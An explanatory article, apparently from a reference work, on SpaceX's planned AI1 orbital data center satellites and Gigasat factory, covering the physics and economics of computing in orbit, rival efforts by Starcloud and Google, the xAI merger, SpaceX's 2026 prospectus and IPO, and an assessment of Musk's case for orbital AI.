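# SpaceX's AI1 orbital data center satellite and Gigasat factory

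## What an orbital data center is and what had been tried by the end of 2025

On June 8, 2026, days before its stock market listing, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX showed the design of AI1, a satellite that carries about one rack of AI chips. It also announced Gigasat, a Texas factory meant to build these satellites by the thousand. By early December, SpaceX had enlarged the design, its new Starship rocket had reached orbit, and US regulators had licensed up to one million of the satellites, but no AI1 had flown.

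An orbital data center is one or more satellites that do computing work for users on Earth, powered by their own solar panels. Satellites have carried computers for decades, mostly to steer and to process the images or signals they collect. The newer idea is to launch the kind of chips used in data centers on the ground and have them do the same jobs in orbit, such as answering chatbot queries.

### Watts, racks and power stations

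The AI industry usually measures computing capacity in watts, the unit of electric power. Chip counts would be misleading because one new chip can do the work of several old ones, and the electricity supply often limits how many chips a site can hold. Wattage also shows how much heat the operator must remove, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. But it is a poor measure of useful output because newer chips do more work per watt.

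The chips in a data center sit in racks, wardrobe-sized metal cabinets that hold the computers with their power supplies and cables. A rack in a general-purpose data center draws around 10 kilowatts (10,000 watts), and one in an AI data center draws around 60 kilowatts. The GB300 rack from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, holds 72 processors and draws about 140 kilowatts.

Averaged over day and night, a US home uses a little over one kilowatt, so a GB300 rack needs about as much power as 115 homes. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and would run about 7,000 of these racks if none of it went to cooling. The world's average electricity use is about 3.5 terawatts, or 3,500 gigawatts. SpaceX sets its targets in gigawatts per year, which measure the power draw of the new computing hardware it wants to put into orbit each year. At about one rack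 per satellite, one gigawatt per year would require roughly 7,000 satellites a year.

### Low Earth orbit and the line between day and night

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. It is the cheapest part of space to reach, and signals travel between it and the ground in a few thousandths of a second. A satellite at 650 kilometers circles the Earth in about 98 minutes. In most low orbits, a satellite spends around a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, so it needs either heavy batteries or chips that can sit idle.

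A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of the Earth's shadow. The orbit passes close to the poles, and the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbital plane once a year as the Earth circles the Sun, which keeps the orbit at a nearly fixed angle to the Sun. In a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, the satellite follows the line between day and night, so its panels are in sunlight almost all the time.

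Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a dawn-dusk satellite at 650 kilometers passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit for about three months of the year, for up to 20 minutes at a time. Over the full year, it is in sunlight about 96 percent of the time. The satellites stay above the line between day and night while the Earth turns beneath them, so some places on the ground have to wait longer for a response.

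### The case for orbit and the case against

Companies want to put data centers in orbit partly because solar panels produce more energy there. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a Google paper by Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), estimates that a panel in a suitable orbit collects up to eight times as much energy per year as one at a middle latitude on Earth. The advantage over a panel in a sunny desert is closer to five times. The idea of collecting solar power in space appeared in a 1941 short story by Isaac Asimov, but getting the electricity to the ground has always been difficult. An orbital data center uses the electricity in orbit and sends down only data, which is much easier. It also needs no grid connection or land, both of which AI companies have had trouble getting. By July 2026, local opposition had blocked about $130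 billion worth of data center projects in the United States.

The first difficulty is launch, because every kilogram costs money. Cooling is also hard, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite must shed it as infrared light from large panels called radiators. Charged particles from the Sun and deep space slowly degrade chips and can flip bits in their memory. Technicians can't replace failed parts as they routinely do on the ground, so the operator has to launch spares or accept the loss. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), an overview of the field from August, adds the difficulty of integrating the computer with the spacecraft, since the software that assigns work has to account for the satellite's power, temperature and position at each moment.

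### Starcloud's first satellite

Starcloud, a US startup founded in January 2024 under the name Lumen Orbit, was the first company to put a data center AI chip into orbit. It proposed several gigawatts of computing in space in a 2024 white paper. In November 2025 it launched Starcloud-1, a test satellite with a single Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use in very large numbers on the ground. Nvidia described the chip as 100 times more powerful than any graphics processor flown before.

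In December 2025 Starcloud used the chip for both of the main kinds of AI work, inference and training. For inference, which means using a finished model to answer queries, it ran Gemma, a language model that Google lets anyone download. It also trained nanoGPT, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its output improves, and no company had done this with a language model in space before.

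An ordinary commercial chip had survived a launch and worked for at least some weeks, but it used little power. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gave 150 kilowatts for the June design of AI1, about 200 times as much. A single chip needs only a small radiator and does not have to exchange data with other chips. A model that fits on one chip is also far smaller than the leading models, which companies train on many thousands of chips at once.

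Starcloud nonetheless raised $170 million in March 2026 and another $250 million in August. The August round included Nvidia and valued the company at $2.3 billion. Starcloud has applied for a license for its own constellation, and in May it ordered laser links for its next 25 satellites from SpaceX, its largest competitor. The cloud company Crusoe planned to put its service on a Starcloud satellite due in late 2026 and to rent out the chips from early 2027.

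### Project Suncatcher: satellites a few hundred meters apart

Google announced its own research effort, Project Suncatcher, in the same month as Starcloud's launch, with the paper by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues as its technical basis. Their design uses many smaller satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit instead of one giant station, which people or robots would have to assemble in space. Each satellite carries solar panels, radiators and TPUs (tensor processing units), the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centers.

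Splitting the computer up this way makes communication harder, because chips working together on a large model constantly exchange results. In Google's clusters on the ground, each chip has connections of hundreds of gigabits per second. Laser links sold for satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second in total, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wanted about 10,000. Standard data center equipment can come close by sending 24 wavelengths of infrared light in one beam, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 9,600.

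That equipment needs much more light at the receiving end, about 0.24 milliwatts. In the paper's example, a telescope 10 centimeters wide would catch at best 1.6 microwatts from a sender 5,000 kilometers away, 150 times too little. Because a laser beam spreads out, the received power *P* falls with the square of the distance *d*:

*P* ∝ 1/*d*²

The satellites must be about 12 times closer, or roughly 400 kilometers apart, to gain a factor of 150. According to the paper, the full 24 colors can be used up to about 300 kilometers. Much shorter distances provide a second gain because the beams stay narrow enough for several to run side by side. At 320 meters, 16 small telescopes, each with its own full set of colors, fit in the space of the single large one. In a laboratory bench test, the team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction through open air. This confirmed the method over a short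 distance between fixed points, at a fraction of the speed the design requires.

The example cluster therefore has 81 satellites inside a circle of 1 kilometer radius, at an altitude of 650 kilometers, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. Each satellite follows a slightly different ellipse around the Earth, and all the ellipses take the same time to complete, so the satellites return to their starting positions together without engines holding them in formation. The cluster changes shape twice per orbit. The Earth's bulge would gradually pull it apart, but a tiny change in the cluster's proportions cuts the drift to less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center, which is a small correction for a satellite's thrusters.

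These results come from simulations with simplified physics. Nobody has flown a formation this large and this tight, and a satellite that lost control in it could hit others 100 meters away.

### The proton-beam test

Google's evidence on radiation is more direct. The team took a Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, and fired protons at the chip while it ran AI software. They measured the dose in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule of absorbed energy per kilogram). They expected about 150 rad a year in the planned orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

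The fast memory next to the processor was the weakest part. It began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the dose it would have to survive. The other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rad, which was 20 times the requirement and the highest dose the team tried on a single chip. The accumulated dose caused no permanent failure.

Slow wear from radiation therefore looks manageable for this chip, but single particles are more of a problem. About once every 17 rad, a proton changed the result of a calculation without being detected, which engineers call silent data corruption. At 150 rad a year, that makes about nine wrong results per chip per year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that if the chip answers one query a second, about one answer in 3 million will be wrong, which they consider probably acceptable. The memory also had errors it could detect but not repair,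 once every 44 rad, or three to four times a year.

Training is different because a hidden error can carry over into all later steps, and because errors add up across chips. At the measured rate, a job on 10,000 chips would suffer a silent error about every six minutes. The paper leaves open how much damage these errors would do and how well software could catch them.

The yearly dose depends on the shielding, which adds to launch costs because 10 millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. A proton beam also does not reproduce the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, which are rarer than protons but deposit more energy.

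### The $200 threshold

The best-known number from the paper is a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the level at which Google expected orbit to start competing with the ground. It comes from a short calculation. Spread the cost of launching a satellite over the power it supplies and the years it lasts:

launch cost per kilowatt per year = (mass × price per kilogram) ÷ (power × lifetime)

The team used a satellite from Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, as its example. The satellite weighs 575 kilograms, has solar panels that produce an estimated 28 kilowatts, and lasts five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, the price the team assumed for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, the formula gives a launch cost of about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, it gives about $810. Electricity for data centers in the United States costs between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year.

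So at $200 per kilogram, launching the satellite costs about as much as the electricity bill it replaces. The calculation leaves out the price of the satellite and is not presented as a full economic study. It also uses the weight of a communications satellite, which has no rack of AI chips and no radiators to cool one. The result depends heavily on weight per kilowatt. For OneWeb and Iridium satellites, which weigh more per kilowatt, the same launch price works out to about $7,000 per kilowatt per year.

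To estimate when the price might fall that far, the team used SpaceX's record, in which the price per kilogram dropped by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total mass launched. They started from $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes, where SpaceX stood when it introduced its Falcon Heavy rocket. Reaching $200 would take almost ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes. At 200 tonnes per flight, that is some 1,800 Starship launches, or about 180 a year until 2035. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, the price would be near $300, and the launch cost would still fall within the range of US electricity bills. The team warns that the estimate depends heavily on the chosen starting point. It also assumes that the trend from the Falcon rockets will hold for Starship, which is a very different rocket.

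According to the paper, cooling, fast links to the ground and repair still need work. Even so, Google concluded that neither fundamental physics nor "insurmountable economic barriers" ruled the idea out, as Satellite Today reported in *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025).

### Google's prototype in orbit

As of November 2025, Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from space. Planet said the two would fly in tandem, connected by a fast link. A single satellite launched first, from California on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on October 1, 2026. It is the size of a refrigerator, according to Ruwitch and Brumfiel (2026) in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*.

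On October 30 Google announced what it called the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit, a haiku by Gemma 4 (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). It was a first only for TPUs, since Starcloud had run an earlier Gemma on its Nvidia chip in orbit ten months before.

*Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the satellite carries four TPUs and generates up to 1 kilowatt, which allows it to run one TPU at a time for about 20 minutes. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) gives 15 minutes and names heat as the limit. Power and heat may both limit the run time. Either way, the satellite computes in short bursts, whereas a commercial data center has to run around the clock. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the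 flight "a very minimal test" and said that the radiators were among the satellite's heaviest parts.

Google wants to keep the satellite working for a year while it studies how heat and radiation affect the chips. If the chips hold up, it plans to launch two satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them. This would be the project's first test in space of the link that the 81-satellite cluster depends on.

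## January to May 2026: the application for a million satellites and the share prospectus

On January 30, 2026, about three months after Starcloud launched its chip, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellite constellations, to launch up to one million orbital data center satellites. According to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of March. These made up roughly three quarters of all active maneuverable satellites, so one million would be almost 80 times the number of such satellites run by all operators combined.

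By the end of May, computing in orbit had become a central part of SpaceX's case to investors. SpaceX also needed their money much more than before, because it had merged with an AI company that was losing billions of dollars a year.

### A million satellites without a design

The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a public notice of February 4, describes satellites that would fly at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, in layers up to 50 kilometers thick. Some would be in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, where they would pass through the Earth's shadow on most circuits.

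Lasers would carry most of the data. Each satellite could connect to others in the new constellation and to SpaceX's existing Starlink satellites, which would send the results to ground stations. SpaceX also asked to use two radio bands, on the condition that it would not interfere with other users and could not demand protection from their interference.

In the application, SpaceX called the constellation a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by the energy they use. A Type II civilization uses the entire output of its star, which for the Sun is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At 150 kilowatts each, a million satellites would draw 150 gigawatts, which is about 4 percent of the world's average electricity use and one part in 2.5 quadrillion of the Sun's output.

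The notice contains almost nothing about the satellite itself, omitting its mass, size, power, chip and cooling system, and it doesn't give the number of satellites for each altitude. SpaceX planned different versions of the hardware for different layers. It asked to leave some standard items off the FCC's technical form, including details of how it would arrange the orbits.

SpaceX also asked for an exemption from two FCC rules. One normally requires an operator to launch half of a constellation within six years and the rest within nine, and the other requires it to post a bond that it can lose if it falls behind. SpaceX also wanted the FCC to consider its application alone, instead of together with competing requests for the same frequencies. On these terms, SpaceX could launch up to one million satellites but would not have to launch any particular number by a set date.

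### The merger with xAI

On February 2, three days after the application, SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI, which develops the Grok language models and owns the social network X. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive, had started xAI in 2023. SpaceX paid in shares, and *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

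Musk gave electricity as the reason, writing in a statement quoted by ITWeb that solutions on Earth could not meet AI's demand for power "even in the near-term". Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. In the prospectus, SpaceX supported the argument about electricity with figures on US generation, which grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

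xAI's own record on the ground weakens the near-term part of this argument. Its Colossus II data center, near Memphis, Tennessee, started its first 210 megawatts of computing in 91 days and another 220 megawatts in 64 days. The industry usually needs about two years for 100 megawatts. xAI avoided the wait for a grid connection largely by generating its own power from natural gas, which led to lawsuits over turbines that it allegedly ran without permits. So a company could still get power quickly on Earth if it accepted the pollution and the legal risk. Whether that would work for a hundred times as much computing is much less clear.

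The merger also changed SpaceX's finances. The prospectus divides the company into three businesses and counts xAI as part of it for the whole of 2025:

| 2025, in billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| AI (xAI, including X) | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
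| Total | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

Without AI, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of $3.8 billion. Rockets and Starlink together earned $7.8 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and some other items, nearly enough to cover the $8.0 billion they spent on equipment and buildings. By the same measure, the AI business lost $1.2 billion. It also spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings, so lenders and shareholders had to cover a gap of about $14 billion.

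Spending then accelerated in the first quarter of 2026, when SpaceX put $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into AI. By comparison, it had raised just over $9 billion from shareholders for rockets and Starlink in its entire history. Its cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion that quarter, and by the end of March it owed $29.1 billion. A $20 billion bridge loan, meant to fund the company until it gets longer-term financing, comes due in September 2027 unless SpaceX extends it.

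A share sale could raise money on this scale. *xAI Blasts Off* put the goal at roughly $50 billion in February, and RobotToday's *SpaceX S-1 Flags Orbital AI Data Centres as High-Risk, Early-Stage Ventures* (2026) put it at up to $75 billion in April. AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) noted that funding for the AI industry's construction boom was showing early signs of strain.

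In *SpaceX's Million-Satellite Ambition*, the consultancy Forrester treats the application and the merger, which came close together and ahead of a possible listing, as a way to raise SpaceX's valuation. The timing and the lack of a satellite design in the application fit that interpretation. But a company that wanted to build the constellation would also have needed the license and the money, so the timing is weak evidence about how serious the plan was.

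### What SpaceX promised investors

SpaceX submitted a confidential draft of the prospectus, known as an S-1, to the US securities regulator on April 1. It published a version in May and amended it on June 1. In the amended version, SpaceX expects to start launching AI satellites "as early as 2028". They would mainly do inference, and SpaceX believes they can eventually compute more cheaply than data centers on the ground. This timetable is hard to reconcile with Musk's February estimate that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing by early 2029 at the latest, perhaps only a year after the first of these satellites launched.

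The long-term goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, and it has no date. Musk had already given the figure in his February statement, as Telecompetitor reported, along with a possible later increase to one terawatt. It comes from a simple multiplication:

1,000,000 tonnes per year × 100 kilowatts per tonne = 100 gigawatts per year

Both numbers on the left are far from anything SpaceX has done. In 2025 it launched about 2,200 tonnes, more than 80 percent of the world total, so a million tonnes would be about 450 times as much. Starship V3, the current version of its large rocket, is supposed to carry 100 tonnes, so it would have to fly 10,000 times a year, or about once every 53 minutes. A planned version with twice the capacity would need half as many flights.

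SpaceX would also have to produce twice as much power per tonne as the Starlink satellite in Google's cost example, while adding a rack of AI chips and its radiators. That Starlink satellite produces about 49 kilowatts per tonne.

The launch price is the third assumption. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. That would bring it to $185 or less, below Google's $200 threshold.

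SpaceX also tied part of Musk's pay to computing beyond Earth. About 302 million of his shares vest only if the company's market value reaches a series of targets and it completes data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. One hundred terawatts is 1,000 times the 100-gigawatt goal and almost 30 times the world's average electricity use. SpaceX hopes to build satellites in factories on the Moon so that it can deploy more than it can launch from Earth.

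SpaceX estimates its total addressable market, meaning everything that customers might spend in its fields, at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of this, or 93 percent, but brought in only 17 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

Only $2.4 trillion of the AI figure is for AI infrastructure, however, while $22.7 trillion is for enterprise applications. Orbital data centers would therefore compete directly in about 8 percent of the claimed market. Their connection to the rest is indirect. SpaceX argues that cheaper computing would let it run better models at lower prices and so win more customers for Grok, but that also depends on how good Grok is.

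### The risks SpaceX listed

US law requires a company to warn investors about what could go wrong, and these warnings also help protect it from later lawsuits. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), an April report on the draft, made this point. The general warning about unproven technology is therefore partly routine and doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail, but several of the more specific warnings are informative.

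SpaceX wrote that deploying AI satellites in large numbers would be "economically compelling" only with a fully reusable Starship. Without full reuse and quick turnaround, SpaceX could still launch some early satellites, but more slowly and at a higher cost. Starship had made 12 test flights by June 1, and SpaceX expected it to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year. SpaceX also warned that it might put its own satellites ahead of launches for other customers, including the US government.

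Chips are another limit, because SpaceX needs "significantly more than are currently available" to it and had no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. The processors at Colossus II draw about 2 kilowatts each, including the equipment around them. At that rate, each year's 100 gigawatts would take about 50 million processors. SpaceX hopes to make many of its own chips at Terafab, a planned factory project with Tesla and Intel, but neither partner was obliged to stay in the project.

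SpaceX overstated one part of its warning about conditions in space. It wrote that nobody had operated or even attempted to operate AI computing in orbit, and that the effects of space on such equipment were untested. Starcloud had run and trained language models on its chip in orbit months earlier, and Google had tested a TPU in a proton beam. The Next Web named Starcloud as a competitor in its report on the warning, and SpaceX listed an article by Starcloud's chief executive among the prospectus's sources. The statement was correct for a satellite with a whole rack of chips.

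It also seems to conflict with SpaceX's claim elsewhere in the prospectus to have "already solved the hardest part" of developing AI satellites. The company means mass production, laser links and operating a large constellation. Starlink has demonstrated all three, but none of its satellites has had to cool a rack of AI chips.

SpaceX also expects its satellites to wear out before the computers inside them do, which would leave it less time to recover the price of the expensive chips. The Next Web pointed out that new generations of chips arrive every two to three years, and that an operator can't easily replace old chips in orbit. If chips lose their commercial value that quickly, a short satellite life matters less.

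Two of the risks would remain even if every satellite worked. A breakthrough in energy on Earth, for example in nuclear power, could remove much of the cost advantage of orbit. And if demand for AI grew more slowly than SpaceX expects, data centers on the ground might be enough.

### The Anthropic and Google contracts

SpaceX already provided AI computing to large customers from data centers on the ground. In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with xAI, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. In return, Anthropic gets the use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, at the Colossus and Colossus II data centers.

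At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI business's revenue in 2025. The contract runs for three years, but after the first three months either company can end it with 90 days' notice, during which Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion.

The press reported a separate computing contract with Google worth $920 million a month. SpaceX did not name Google when it described its computing contracts in the June 1 prospectus, but it expected to sign more agreements like the one with Anthropic. Because SpaceX planned no AI satellites before 2028, any computing it supplied to Google before then would also have to come from computers on the ground.

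The commentary site SpaceWar called the Anthropic contract the most revealing disclosure in the S-1. It noted that SpaceX's balance sheet included $23.85 billion in servers and networking equipment, while the orbital program did not yet appear among the assets. The contract is good evidence that AI companies will pay SpaceX for computing, but not that they would pay for computing in orbit.

Anthropic's payments make the AI business easier to finance. A full year of them would roughly match the $14 billion gap of 2025, not counting the cost of running the chips. But by early 2026, SpaceX was spending on AI equipment and buildings at an annual rate of about $31 billion.

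## June 2026: the announcement and Musk's case for computing in orbit

On June 8, four days before SpaceX shares began trading, Musk posted a half-hour video on X that included many of the details missing from the January application. It covered the design of AI1, plans for the Gigasat factory, and a far faster schedule than the one in the prospectus.

### The video

The host, Dan Huot, interviewed Musk and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, at the company's existing plant in Bastrop, Texas, which makes Starlink terminals. Musk spent most of the first eight minutes on the Kardashev scale, going by the time stamps in Sozai's transcript of the video, *JUST RECORDED*. The interview then covered Starship, followed by about nine minutes on the satellites and the factory. Near the end, after Musk described an electromagnetic launcher that would shoot satellites off the Moon,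 the video ran for almost two minutes without any talking.

The renderings of AI1 showed solar panels 70 meters from tip to tip, a radiator and a small body for the chips. Musk said its computing power would average 120 kilowatts and peak at 150, and called the design "kind of a draft version of the version 1". SpaceX had also not settled on a chip, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). It had a reference design for Nvidia chips and planned another for Google's TPUs.

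Dahl described the engineering problem as getting power to the chips and waste heat out into space. Musk thought AI1 would be easier to design than a Starlink satellite, which needs far more complicated antennas. He said the project required no "magic" because SpaceX had already developed much of the technology for Starlink V3, its third-generation internet satellite. Howell (2026) noted in *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* that orbital data centers were still "mostly notional".

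Gigasat got less time in the announcement. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* described a slide showing a site of more than 1,000 acres with over 11 million square feet of buildings. Musk said SpaceX was already building the solar factory there and would start on the satellite factory "soon".

### Four days before the listing

SpaceX had already set its share price when the video came out. A company normally sets its price after a roadshow, once it knows what investors will pay, but Nusca (2026), in *Breaking convention, SpaceX sets IPO price before roadshow*, reported on June 4 that SpaceX had set its price first. The price of $135 a share valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

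SpaceX confirmed that price on the evening of June 11, and trading began the next day. The company sold more than 555 million shares for about $75 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, and the stock closed at $160.95, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The 19 percent gain brought the company's value to $2.1 trillion, according to Axios' *SpaceX shoots 19% higher in first day of trading* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026) put it at $2.4 trillion six days later.

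By August 4 SpaceX had lost close to $500 billion of its peak value, according to Gerut (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gave a price of $127.44, about 6 percent below what the first buyers had paid. These price movements are weak evidence about AI1, because each share is also a stake in Starlink, the rockets and xAI.

A charitable explanation for the video's timing is that it let buyers judge the design before the sale. SpaceX was asking the public for $75 billion, partly to pay for a satellite it had barely described. Musk also told viewers to take the schedule "with a grain of salt" and said it was not a promise. Because SpaceX had already announced its share price, the video didn't bring in more money per share.

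The AI1 video also looks like promotion. US "gun-jumping" rules restrict publicity around a securities offering. According to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026), they are meant to stop a company from using selective publicity to build interest before investors can read the full registration statement. SpaceX had published its prospectus on May 20, so this concern mostly did not apply. But companies usually stay quiet until the sale anyway, which is why PitchBook's *Countdown to launch* (2026) called the video an unusual move. TechSpot (2026) considered it as much a sales pitch as a technical roadmap.

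SpaceX knew the custom and had told employees in December 2025 not to discuss or hype the offering, including on social media, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Notify Employees of Quiet Period Ahead of IPO* (2025). Yet in early June it streamed Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, interviewing Musk in front of hundreds of the bank's wealthy clients. Someone who had worked on dozens of offerings told The Information they had "never seen anything like that". SpaceX also wanted to attract small investors, who are more likely to watch a video than read a prospectus of about 300 pages. It planned to sell them up to 30 percent of the shares, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Sells Rocket Business Hype in 17-Minute Video Pitch* (2026).

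The best evidence that the video was promotion rather than disclosure is its schedule. In its roadshow presentation of June 4, filed with the regulator as part of its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), SpaceX still expected to deploy AI satellites "as early as 2028". In private meetings, it told investors to expect the first demonstrations in late 2027, before any service that earned money, Quartz reported, citing Reuters. In the video, four days after the filing, Musk was more optimistic and aimed for a rate of one gigawatt per year by the end of 2027, which means several hundred satellites a month. It's hard to see how SpaceX could run its first demonstration in late 2027 and reach that rate within weeks.

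Investors who felt misled would also have less recourse than usual. The Information reported that SpaceX's bylaws restrict shareholder lawsuits and send some disputes to arbitration.

### Musk's argument

Musk never set out his case for orbit step by step, but his remarks in the video and earlier in the year add up to this:

1. AI will need more electricity than people can supply on Earth.
2. Sunlight in orbit is practically unlimited.
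3. SpaceX can mass-produce satellites that use it, and Starship can launch them.
4. Therefore most new AI computing will go to orbit.

Musk had already predicted in February that within five years there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth, as Ma (2026) reported in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*.

**Electricity on Earth.** The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average, based on Musk's remark that a terawatt is twice its consumption. US generation recently grew by less than 3 percent a year, or under 15 gigawatts. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that Musk said in August that SpaceX alone would "conservatively" build 6 to 8 gigawatts of new data centers in 2027. Running at full power, these would use around half of a year's growth in generation, which helps explain why he worries about supply.

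But the same target weakens his case, because he evidently thinks SpaceX can find several gigawatts of power on the ground in a single year, and possibly more than 10. Past growth is also a poor guide to what is possible, because US demand was nearly flat for much of that time and utilities had little reason to build.

The premise is much stronger at a larger scale. Musk expects the chip industry to reach an output of about 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year. If world electricity supply grew by 3 percent a year, it would gain about 105 gigawatts annually, and the new chips would use nearly all of that. Musk's argument depends on the industry being unable to get that much power on the ground, and nobody has shown whether it could.

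In the video Musk gave a physical reason for the limit. Most of the Earth is water, he said, and much of the land is too far north or south, so the usable area for solar power is "quite small". This doesn't hold up at the scales he is proposing. He assumes that a square meter of panel in orbit supplies 250 watts. The same panel in a sunny desert collects about a fifth as much over the year, or 50 watts on average:

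1 terawatt ÷ 50 watts per square meter = 20,000 square kilometers

That is a square about 140 kilometers on a side, or a little over one ten-thousandth of the Earth's land. Gaps between the panels would increase the area, but the Earth has enough room. The extra land and the huge batteries needed for the night would be expensive, and local opposition is a serious obstacle.

Musk is right that sunlight will not run out. At his figure, a terawatt in orbit would take about 4,000 square kilometers of panels, which is tiny compared with the space around the Earth. But sunlight is also free on the ground, and SpaceX has to make and launch every square meter of panel it uses in orbit.

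Musk's larger goal is to capture one "microsol", a millionth of the Sun's output. By his own figure, the Earth intercepts about half a billionth, so a microsol is 2,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Even a solid shell of satellites in low orbit couldn't collect that much, because it would intercept only slightly more sunlight than the Earth does. So the video ended on the Moon, where Musk wants to make satellites and launch them into deep space. Even if the Moon added a thousand terawatts of capacity a year, the rate he imagines, reaching a microsol would take about 380,000 years. The Kardashev scale may explain his motivation, but it doesn't help assess whether AI1 is a good place to run chatbots in 2028.

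SpaceX deployed more than 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025, so it has better evidence than anyone else that it can mass-produce satellites. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026) called a 2027 production start credible, partly because making solar arrays, wiring and satellite bodies in volume is largely conventional work. Reaching one gigawatt per year would be much harder than starting production, because it requires two to three times as many satellites as SpaceX launched in 2025, all of a new and larger type.

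Even if all three of Musk's premises are true, it doesn't follow that most new computing will go to orbit. A company short of power on Earth can instead pay more for electricity, burn gas on site as xAI did, or build in another country. Musk's conclusion holds only if orbit is cheaper than all of these, or at least quicker, and in the video he gave no price for a satellite or for the computing it would supply.

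Moving to orbit wouldn't relieve a chip shortage, because a satellite needs the same processors as a data center on the ground. Musk expects the world's chip industry to reach 100 gigawatts a year, and he wants to launch the same amount. Either nearly every new AI chip would have to go into orbit, or Terafab, the planned chip factory, would have to match the output of the rest of the industry within a few years.

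Musk also needs customers. He said of launching a terawatt a year, "I think there will be an appetite for that, but we'll see." The computing work has to suit satellites, too. SpaceX expects them to do mostly inference, so training the largest models could stay on the ground even if computing in orbit turned out to be cheap.

For now, SpaceX is investing in computing on the ground. It spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, about twice as much as in the first (Sataua, 2026). It plans to add at least 6 gigawatts on the ground in 2027, while even on Musk's schedule the orbital rate reaches one gigawatt per year only at the end of that year. These plans suggest that Musk expects the next few gigawatts of computing to be in Tennessee. SpaceX could still switch to orbit later, and the ground sites could help pay for it.

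### From one gigawatt to a terawatt

Musk wants to reach one gigawatt per year by the end of 2027 and then, "aspirationally", to multiply that rate by ten each year, reaching 10 gigawatts per year by the end of 2028 and 100 by the end of 2029. He has set no date for reaching a terawatt per year, which depends on progress in chipmaking.

These targets are rates, but Tom's Hardware at one point described the 2027 target as one gigawatt of capacity in orbit. SpaceX could reach an annualized rate of one gigawatt by launching a twelfth of a gigawatt, or about 560 to 690 satellites, in December 2027.

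The number of satellites depends on whether SpaceX counts peak or average power. Musk didn't specify, so the table shows the number for each. It also shows the weight, based on SpaceX's figure of roughly 70 kilowatts per tonne, which TechSpot quoted.

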